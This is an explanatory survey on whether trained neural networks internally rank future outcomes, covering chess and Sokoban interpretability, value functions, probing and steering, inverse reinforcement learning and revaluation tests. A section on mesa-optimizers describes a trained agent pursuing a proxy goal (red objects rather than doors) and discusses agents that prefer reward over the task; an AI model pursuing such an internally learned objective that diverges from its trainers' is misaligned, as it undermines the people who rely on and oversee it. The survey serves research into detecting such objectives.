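# Do trained neural networks internally represent value orderings over future outcomes?

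## What it would mean for a network to rank future outcomes

A neural network that has learned to act well may choose actions by comparing the futures they would lead to. It may also apply learned rules that never represent those futures. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, can investigate whether trained networks do one, the other or a mixture of both. The answer matters to AI safety because a network that ranks outcomes internally may rank them differently from the people who trained it. Most of the vocabulary for this topic comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards.

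*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle in which White has exactly one winning move, a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player could find the knight move by following each line of moves, comparing the final positions and noticing that one of them is checkmate. A player who has met many similar arrangements of knight, rook and king might instead recognise the pattern and play the sacrifice on sight. Both methods produce the same move. A network using the second method would rely on heuristics about the current position. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to play purely from its geometry.

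### Values and orderings

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for much of this, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets them out. A policy, written π, maps the situation an agent is in (the state, s) to an action a, or to a probability for each available action. A reward, r, is a number that scores a single step: in chess it might be 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. The state value is the total reward to expect from a state onwards if the agent follows π:

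V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value is the same quantity for a state and a candidate action:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here E is the average over all the futures that chance and the policy could produce, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formulas differ only in that Q also fixes the first action. An agent with the correct action values for the best possible policy could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

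An outcome ordering is a ranking of future states or results from worse to better. A value function V defines one directly, ranking state s above state s′ when V(s) exceeds V(s′). Since V depends on the policy, the ordering does too. For example, an endgame that ranks high for a master may rank low for a beginner.

The ranking also depends on the discount factor, γ. In Murphy's example, an agent moves up or down a column of five squares and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the bottom. From the middle square with γ = 0.9, moving down has a value of 0.9, while moving up and then coming back has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so down ranks above up. With γ = 1, both moves have a value of 1 because the agent can eventually reach the bottom after either one, so the values no longer give it a reason to move down.

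Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) encountered this kind of tie in practice in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained networks to predict the winning chances that Stockfish, a leading chess program, assigned to positions and moves, and scored every forced checkmate as 100 per cent. One of their networks could have forced checkmate in three moves but began a checkmate in five instead. A network that scores winning lines equally can switch between them until it loses the game through a small mistake.

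Only the order of the action values matters for choosing an action. Doubling or cubing every Q leaves the same action on top. A readout, meaning an estimate of value that a researcher extracts from inside a network, should therefore be judged by how accurately it ranks the actions. Suppose three moves have true winning chances of 40, 88 and 90 per cent. A readout of 1, 2 and 3 ranks them correctly even though its numbers are far off, while a readout of 40, 90 and 88 is within two points on every move but puts the wrong move first. When an action leads to a gamble, an ordering of the possible end states is not enough, because the agent has to weigh a small chance of the best result against a safe middling one. Action values already include those odds, so their order still suffices.

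Kendall's tau, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Ruoss and colleagues used it to compare small networks with different training targets. A network trained to predict state values agreed with Stockfish on the best move in 58.5 per cent of positions, and one trained only to copy Stockfish's best move agreed in 56.7 per cent. On the full ranking of legal moves, however, the copying network's tau was 0.116, compared with 0.215 for the state-value network. Ruoss and colleagues think much of the difference in performance may come from the training data, since the copying network learned from the best moves alone. The example still shows that a policy can be fairly good at picking the top move while its output carries little information about the order of the rest.

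### Look-ahead and recall

A plan is a represented sequence of future actions. Look-ahead means using representations of future moves or states to choose the present action, and a single line of play is enough for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the chess network Leela considers several move sequences, but to count as search under this definition, Leela would also have to compare how good they are.

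*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) contrasts direct optimisation, which computes a new solution for each situation, with amortised optimisation, which learns a function from many solved cases and then applies it. It is called amortised because the computation spent on training is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little computation. In one comparison in the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), a learned policy for controlling a simulated humanoid body took 0.65 milliseconds to produce an action, about 1,000 times faster than solving the same problem from scratch. An amortised heuristic is therefore a learned rule that maps the present situation directly to an action. Any comparison of futures happened during training, if it happened at all.

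Whether a network represents how good outcomes are is independent of whether it looks ahead. A network could do both, either one alone, or neither. A driver on the way to the station can illustrate each case.

| | No look-ahead | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **No outcome ordering** | Neither: the driver turns left at the church out of habit | A plan without a value: the driver follows a memorised list of turns, and changes lane now because a left turn comes next |
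| **Outcome ordering** | Recalled value: the driver remembers that the bridge has usually been better than the tunnel, and takes the bridge | Search: the driver traces both routes on a map, estimates each arrival time and takes the earlier one |

Real systems are harder to classify. A chess engine with tree search, which plays out many continuations and scores the positions they reach, clearly belongs with search, but its parts can also work alone. Ruoss and colleagues entered the engine Leela in a tournament in three forms. It was rated 2292 with only the network that proposes moves, 2418 with only the network that rates positions, and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. In the two weaker forms, no program outside the network searches, but the design doesn't show whether something like search happens inside it.

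Representing a plan without representing its value is the combination that sounds least natural, but for a while a network that plays Sokoban seemed to do this. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the network's plan from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and could change its moves by changing the plan. They did not find a representation of each plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search.

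Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this picture in a later analysis of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They argue that the activations that store the plan also resemble action values. Targets add positive activation along a path, obstacles add negative activation, and the stronger of two conflicting paths suppresses the weaker. They now count the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. If they are right, the ranking lay in the strength of the activations that store the plan, and the earlier attempt missed it because it was looking for a separate number. Failing to find an outcome ordering in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

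The training method also doesn't determine which combination a network falls into. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) sorts reinforcement learning algorithms on two axes of its own, whether they optimise plans or policies and whether they compute iteratively or by amortisation. It classes standard "model-free" methods, which give the agent no model of its environment to plan with, as amortised policies. The Sokoban network was trained with such a method but still formed plans.

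There is a further reason why "evaluator or heuristics?" is not a simple either-or: a learned value function is itself amortised. A common way to learn one is temporal-difference learning, which Murphy describes. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm adjusts the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and η sets the size of the correction. Over many steps, the estimates for earlier states come to reflect distant rewards. Once training ends, the network can produce V(s) without evaluating any future states. It has learned an ordering over outcomes through repeated updates, as it might have learned a habit.

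Search, for its part, usually leans on recalled values. No computer can follow every line of chess to the end of the game, so a player or program looks some moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by rule of thumb, for instance by counting up the pieces. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe this scheme in humans and machines under the name "plan-until-habit". With two steps of look-ahead, the estimated value of a line is

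r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂)

where s₂ is the state after two steps and V(s₂) is a stored estimate. Each extra step of look-ahead multiplies the stored estimate by another γ. If that estimate has variance σ², its contribution to the uncertainty falls from γ⁴σ² at two steps to γ⁶σ² at three. The dependence on the stored value shrinks, but it disappears only when the line reaches the end of the game.

An internal evaluator is a part or pattern of a network's activity that encodes an ordering of outcomes and helps to determine what the network does. An amortised heuristic maps patterns directly to moves, without an intermediate quantity that ranks outcomes. An evaluation can come from look-ahead or from recall, and the difference has practical consequences. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a system that relies on stored values needs little computation but cannot adapt to a change in its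 environment until it has experienced the consequences, whereas one that plans with a model can adapt quickly.

### Predicting an outcome and favouring it

A chess commentator can say that a move wins without caring who wins. That is a prediction, whereas a player who chooses moves in order to win also has a preference. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume make the same distinction between beliefs, which aim to represent the world, and desires, which aim to change it. *Active Inference* (2026) applies this distinction to artificial agents. In the type of agent it describes, the designers provide separate parts for beliefs about hidden states and preferences over observations, and the agent acts to reduce the gap between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers. A network trained end to end has no such labelled parts, so a researcher who finds a value inside it has to work out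 whether it is a prediction or a preference.

Predicting an outcome does not by itself determine whether a system pursues it, as the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues show. Their state-value network estimates the winning chances of whichever side is to move. To choose a move, a few lines of code try each legal move, use the network to evaluate the resulting position, and pick the move with the lowest value, because it is then the opponent's turn. The preference for winning lies in this code, since the same network would play to lose if the code picked the highest value instead.

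Many agents have a value head, an output that designers add and train to predict future reward or the result of the game. In Leela, the value head and the output that chooses moves are attached to the same main network, so the shared activations must contain information about value. The choice of move might not depend on that information, though, because the two outputs could rely on largely different features of the position.

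Even information that feeds into the choice may not determine it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which, in the words of its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead". A value-policy dissociation is a state in which the better action can be read from the activations while the network chooses a worse one. The gap between prediction and preference is wider still in language models, since a model may accurately represent that a character's bet is ruinous and still write the bet into the story. Calling a represented value a preference requires evidence that the network tends to choose an action because the value of its outcome is high.

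### Reading and altering activations

Evidence of that kind has to come from the activations, which different networks organize differently. A transformer divides its input into positions and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Every layer updates the vectors, and components called attention heads move information between positions. The positions are pieces of words in a language model, and the 64 squares of the board in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues study. This version has 15 layers and receives only the current board state as input, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass through those layers.

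A recurrent network, by contrast, keeps a hidden state from one time step to the next. The Sokoban network runs three layers three times for each move, which makes nine layers in sequence. Because it keeps its hidden state between moves, it can keep improving a plan over several of them.

The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from them. A researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input with the quantity (such as the value of the position) and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe amounts to a direction p in activation space, and its output for an activation vector h is the dot product h·p. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using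 probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the network. Both probes and interventions need controls.

Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher takes two inputs that differ in a small but important detail, such as one extra piece on the board, and runs the network on the first while replacing the activations at one location with those from the second. If the output changes a lot, that location held information the output depends on. Jenner and colleagues measure the change in log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability the network gives to the correct move; a fall of 1.5 lowers P from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. In the knight puzzle, the location of interest is h4, where the rook will give checkmate two moves later. A large effect there would mean that the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the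 square where the third move lands.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. The component may be as small as a single attention link between two squares. The resulting change shows how much the output depended on the component, but a crude removal can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training and so degrade the output for unrelated reasons.

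Steering adds something. In its basic form the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, h′ = h + p, and watches how behaviour changes. For the Sokoban network Taufeeque and colleagues used a more careful version, which makes the smallest change that brings a probe's reading up to a set level α:

h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If the reading is already at α or above, the procedure changes nothing. If we applied the same procedure to a value instead of a move, it would raise the represented value of one outcome and change the rest of the activations as little as possible. A network that favours high-valued outcomes should then shift towards actions that lead to that outcome, while one that only predicts them should choose as before.

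## Theory: what training and competent behaviour imply about an internal evaluator

Good behaviour does not prove that a network ranks outcomes internally, which is why researchers need to probe and patch it. Some well-known theorems can seem to provide such a proof. The most famous, von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem, concerns preferences over gambles. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, such as being complete and transitive, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of tea and a 40 per cent chance of water. Setting tea at 1 and water at 0 puts coffee at 0.6. That number summarises the person's choices, but it need not exist anywhere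 in their head. A machine that made the same choices by looking them up in a table would have the same utilities. Likewise, the utilities that researchers have fitted to language models' choices need not exist inside the models.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this point in *General agents contain world models* about a related theorem by Savage, which derives a utility function and beliefs from an agent's choices. They note that it may be possible to assign both to an agent that acts purely at random.

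*There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited states that an agent that does not maximise some expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The essay therefore disputes a stronger conclusion that people sometimes draw from these theorems, that such an agent will make choices that are plainly bad for it and so training should weed it out.

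### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main obstacle, which is that many rewards can make the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

There are less trivial cases. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

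r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the version without discounting and cites a 1999 proof that the optimal policy stays the same. If Φ is zero where the episode ends, all the added terms along a path cancel except the first, so every V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s) and every Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This preserves the order of the actions within each state but can change the order of the states.

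For example, in Murphy's column of five squares, the agent earns a reward of 1 at the bottom. With γ = 0.9, this reward ranks each square above the one before it on the way down. If the reward is shaped with Φ = V, the agent gets 0 for every move down and a penalty for every move up (0.171 from the middle square), and all the squares have the same value. Walking straight to the bottom is optimal under both rewards, so we cannot tell from the behaviour of an agent that does this which ordering of squares it has, if it has one.

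Observing an agent in more settings narrows the set of rewards that could explain its behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. With a single environment the reward remains partly undetermined, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates one representative of the set. These results assume that the agent pursues one reward and does so optimally, but whether a trained network does either is part of what we want to find out.

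Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption of optimality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent, in their case a human, by a reward R and a planner p, which is a procedure that turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and output π. For example, someone who keeps winning at chess may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be systematically bad at losing.

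Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not settle which planner and reward the agent has. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does with a planner that greedily takes the most rewarding action. Another reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner take the least rewarding action. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases would take longer to describe than either. The argument depends on measuring description length in a reasonable language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

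Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the policy completely but knows nothing about the mechanism behind it. Interpretability researchers can examine the mechanism, so the result does not rule out finding an evaluator inside a network. But they still face one of the same ambiguities, because a quantity in the activations could be a value or a cost, and only its effect on the choice can show which it is. In the chess program of Ruoss and colleagues, for instance, the lowest number marks the best move.

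### Reading an ordering from action probabilities

Some policies reveal more than their favourite action. Suppose training scores an agent in state s on its expected action value plus a bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. The usual bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a constant α, so the agent maximises

J = Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ]

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve J. Setting the derivatives to zero under this constraint shows that the bracket must have the same value for every action. J is the average of the brackets, so this common value is also the best achievable J, which we can call V(s). Rearranging gives

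log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α

Because the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α). This makes π a softmax policy, which applies the same function to Q/α that language models use to turn their raw output scores (logits) into probabilities. Both Q and V here include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later.

For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels, leaving Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). If an agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α is 1, the first action is worth 0.69 more than the second, and the second 1.10 more than the third. A different α would rescale both differences without changing the order. Because V(s) cancels, the probabilities also can't be used to compare one state with another, which is the same limitation shown earlier with Φ.

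This works only for a suitable policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a greedy policy shows which action has the highest value but not how the others compare. A network that learned by imitation may give a move a probability of 0.3 because 30 per cent of players choose it. Language models trained on human preferences are usually also penalised for straying from an earlier version of the model, the reference policy. In the equations of Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty becomes part of Q, so a common word can have a high probability because it already had one under the reference policy. To isolate the contribution of the learned reward, one has to compare the trained model's probability with the reference policy's.

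Rafailov and colleagues also conclude that a language model is always the optimal Q-function for some reward, which shows how little the identity implies about a network's internals. We can find that reward by calling the logits Q, computing V from them with the formula above, and solving for the reward that makes the two consistent from one word to the next. This would work just as well on a network with random weights, although the resulting reward may be very irregular. So we can read an ordering of actions from any softmax policy, but that ordering may only restate the probabilities. It is evidence about outcomes only if something else links the probabilities to what happens after the action.

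### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure for this reason. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. The cap could be described as maximising the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's agent could be described as maximising a reward for whatever it does. But the cap is not an optimizer, because it does not search for anything.

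Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour mesa-optimizers when tasks are diverse. Their argument compares two places where the work of finding good actions can happen, during training and while the trained network runs. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let x be the optimisation that the network applies to each problem as it runs, and f(x) the cost to training of producing a network that can do this. Training spreads the remainder over N kinds of problem, so each problem receives

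(P − f(x))/N + x

If each extra bit of x uses up more of P than the last, the total peaks where f′(x) = N. If f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, so the best amount of search by the network is 1 bit for two kinds of problem and 10 bits for twenty, provided P is large enough. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that every kind of problem needs a completely different policy. Chess does not fit that assumption well, since a single heuristic, such as looking for knight forks, is useful in many positions.

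A second reason to expect search is compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that training will produce search. Penalising computation time should favour heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. However, memory between steps, as in recurrent networks, makes search easier to learn.

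They thought it plausible that a simple network could play chess well only by learning something like tree search. This prediction is now testable, because networks without built-in search play strong chess. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso, 2023) proposed a Sokoban agent as another test of the mesa-optimizer hypothesis. The hypothesis is narrower than the question of whether a network has an evaluator, because a network that does not search could still recall values.

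If training does produce an internal ranking, the ranking need not match the reward. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that pursues red objects scores perfectly until someone paints the doors blue. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more general argument from how training works. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an action a followed by total reward R changes the network's parameters θ by

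θ ← θ + ηR ∇ log π(a|s)

The reward sets the size and direction of the change to the network's weights, but the network does not need to receive the reward as an input or predict it. Training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and those computations may have been about doors or pizza rather than reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward, for example if it would rather get the reward than eat the pizza. He expects that training usually won't produce such agents.

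Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient training. Critics answer that such training could still produce a network that learns a model of its own reward and plans to obtain it. The Sokoban network makes part of this objection more plausible, because it forms plans despite its model-free training, but this is not evidence that it plans to obtain reward. Turner's argument is about what a network ranks highly, not whether it ranks anything. An agent that compared futures by the amount of pizza in them would be consistent with his view.

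### What general competence requires

Richens and colleagues prove that competence at enough different goals does have a consequence for what an agent must have learned. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that do not change over time. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state completely. The agent receives a goal, such as visiting certain states in a certain order, and acts deterministically. It counts as competent, for given n and δ, if its chance of success on every goal with up to n sub-goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

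The proof extracts a model of the environment by asking the agent to choose between bets. Imagine a robot that pushes a sticky door, which opens with an unknown probability p. A researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives: press the left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press the right button and have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that goes with the likelier alternative. As k rises, it switches from right to left, and if it switches at about 70, then p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action yields an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

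|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.068. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may carry very little information about rare events. The bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not carry any information about the transition probabilities. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

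Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance only on average and derives a constraint on memory. If two histories call for opposite bets, each with clear odds, an agent whose memory is the same after both will get at least one bet wrong. This is closer to a claim about a network's internal states, but as Nayebi stresses, it covers only distinctions that the tasks test. Applied to values, the same reasoning implies that an agent must distinguish situations that call for different actions, but not that a chess player must distinguish a winning position from a losing one when the same move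 is best in both.

None of these theorems is about values. In Richens and colleagues' method, the researcher supplies a goal with each query and recovers the transition probabilities from that goal and the agent's choices, so the method cannot detect a goal of the agent's own. They also note that their proof shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise measures information without specifying its form. It shows that for any reward that is not constant, an optimal policy carries n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. With ten states and four actions that is 20 bits, exactly enough for a lookup table that lists one action per state.

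A lookup table could in principle satisfy the world-model theorem too. It becomes implausible when an agent succeeds at far more goals than it could memorise, and Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. Such an agent must use some compact procedure, and a world model combined with a way of comparing outcomes is a natural candidate. But this last step relies on Hubinger and colleagues' point about compression. The theorem itself requires competence at only a small subset of the goals.

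### How far one pass can look ahead

A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation in a single forward pass, however hard the problem is, so it may be unable to search even when searching would help. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal: if numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute the result of one pass. Such circuits can grow wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, connect this limit to planning, since under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in an environment with states, actions and rewards.

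These results describe how difficulty grows, and they still allow a good deal of planning on problems of ordinary size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that one pass through Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, takes at most 4,490 basic operations in sequence for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The true numbers could be much lower. In a recurrent network the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, so an agent like the Sokoban network has more room to plan.

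Depth also constrains some parts of a search more than others. A network can evaluate many alternatives in parallel, and *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) treats breadth this way while assuming that deeper nesting needs more layers. But a network need not be limited to one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead in a graph, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. The range can grow this fast because if every node already has a list of the nodes within four steps, combining the lists gives everything within eight. However, the construction only tests whether a goal is within reach, not which route is best. The size of its activation vectors also grows with the number of nodes, and a chess network could not set aside room for every position that might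 arise.

In practice, training finds shallower solutions. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs in which several branches of equal length lead from a central node, and asked for the first node on the branch that ends at a target. A model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on problems of one fixed depth managed three steps. GPT-4o reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted any performance detectably above chance as success.

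Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Language models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some problems at all three depths. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' concern that gradient descent may not reach a search algorithm that brings no benefit until it works completely. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the intermediate steps, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

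The only value in the task is whether a node is the target, so it tests look-ahead but not evaluation. Limits on serial depth do little to rule out an evaluator that relies on recalled values. They make long searches within one forward pass less likely and favour combining recalled values with a short look-ahead.

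## Tests that separate an internal evaluator from learned rules of thumb

Psychologists developed revaluation tests to tell whether an animal chooses an action for its outcome or out of habit. They changed how good an outcome was, or which action led to it, and checked whether the animal's choices changed before it could learn better ones by trial and error.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. They then made one group averse to the lever's food and a control group averse to the other food. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, but without getting any food, the first group pressed less than the control group. The rats' pressing apparently depended on a representation of the food. The first group cannot have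 learned to press less by pressing and then tasting the food, because no press produced any. A general loss of appetite does not explain the difference either, because the control group had an aversion of about the same strength.

The result can depend on how much practice an animal has had. In a recent version of the test, described in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just eaten for 45 minutes. But with long repetition, such actions can become habits, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines as behaviour that runs without the goal in memory. For the same reason, researchers may want to test a network at several stages of its training.

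### Two rooms and two doors

Suppose an agent can turn left and walk down a corridor to room X, which holds a reward of 10, or turn right and walk down a corridor to room Y, which holds 5. The agent learns to turn left. A researcher then empties room X and puts the agent directly inside, so that it discovers the loss without having turned left. When the agent next starts from the beginning, the direction it turns depends on what it has stored.

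An agent with a fixed policy turns left because it stores only the instruction to turn left. An agent with action values also turns left, because it stores Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 5. Simple temporal-difference learning updates an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so neither number has changed.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed an intermediate design, the successor representation. For each action a, the agent stores M(a, s′), the number of future visits it expects to make to each state s′, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward in each state separately, as w(s′), and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

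Q(a) = Σ M(a, s′) w(s′)

If we ignore discounting, M(left, X) = 1 and M(left, Y) = 0. When the agent finds room X empty, w(X) drops to 0, so Q(left) falls to 0 and the agent turns right. An agent with full look-ahead stores where each door leads and what each room contains. It computes both values when it chooses, and it also turns right.

Next the researcher puts the reward of 10 back in room X, lets the agent find it there, and swaps the doors, so that turning left now leads to room Y. The researcher then starts the agent at the far end of each corridor, so that it walks through both doors without choosing a corridor. The successor agent still has M(left, X) = 1 for the turn at the start, because it updates that number only when it turns left again. It therefore goes left and gets 5. Only the agent with full look-ahead combines the new position of the doors with the contents of the rooms.

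| What the agent uses | Room X drops to 0 | Rewards restored, doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Left | Left |
| Stored action values | Left (10 against 5) | Left (10 against 5) |
| Successor representation | Right (0 against 5) | Left (10 against 5) |
| Full look-ahead | Right (0 against 5) | Right (5 against 10) |

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in simulated mazes when they changed the rewards in one test and blocked a passage in another. An agent that failed a test failed it under every parameter setting, so learning speed does not explain the difference between the designs. They also point out that an agent with stored values can replay remembered experiences between trials and, with enough replay, reach values comparable to those from look-ahead.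 Passing both tests therefore shows that the agent updated its values at some point before the choice, though not necessarily while choosing.

The table's first two rows are identical because an agent with stored action values fails both tests, just as a fixed policy does. Yet this agent has an internal evaluator, since it ranks its options and chooses by that ranking. So although revaluation tests can detect an evaluation that updates when the facts change, they cannot distinguish an outdated evaluation from none.

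### When training has covered the change

Researchers usually keep a network's weights fixed while they test it, so the information that a room is empty has to come from the network's input or its memory of earlier inputs. Suppose we train a network on many versions of the two-room problem, with an input that describes both rewards and the position of the doors. If each reward is always 0, 5 or 10, there are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible inputs. The network could memorise the correct turn for each one, and this amortised mapping from descriptions to turns would pass both revaluation tests. Adams and Dickinson did not face this difficulty with their rats.

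A better test uses changes that training did not include, such as a reward of 7, a third room or a combination of rewards and doors that the researcher held back. Success on these makes memorisation less likely, but some rules of thumb also generalise well. If training always put the larger reward in the brighter room of a maze, "go to the brighter room" would work for rewards of any size. The researcher would have to think of this rule to design a test that breaks it, and a large network may have learned many rules that nobody thinks of. Evidence from the activations can help, because an evaluator should contain an intermediate quantity that ranks the outcomes.

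### Four criteria for an internal evaluator

A pattern of activity is a good candidate for an internal evaluator if it meets four criteria:

1. A probe can decode the ordering of outcomes from it better than from the raw input, from an untrained network or with a rule specific to the task.
2. The decoded ordering changes when the outcomes change and the surface features do not.
3. Altering the pattern alters the choice in the predicted direction, and control alterations of equal size do not.
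4. The same code scores several alternatives.

A network without an evaluator can pass any one of these.

Decoding tests need baselines because information about value is often easy to find. Counting the pieces on a chessboard predicts the winner fairly well, so a probe that predicts the winner from a network's activations may have found only the piece count. An untrained network also passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and a flexible probe may compute the value from that by itself. To find out how much the trained network contributes, the researcher has to fit the same type of probe, using the same data, to each baseline.

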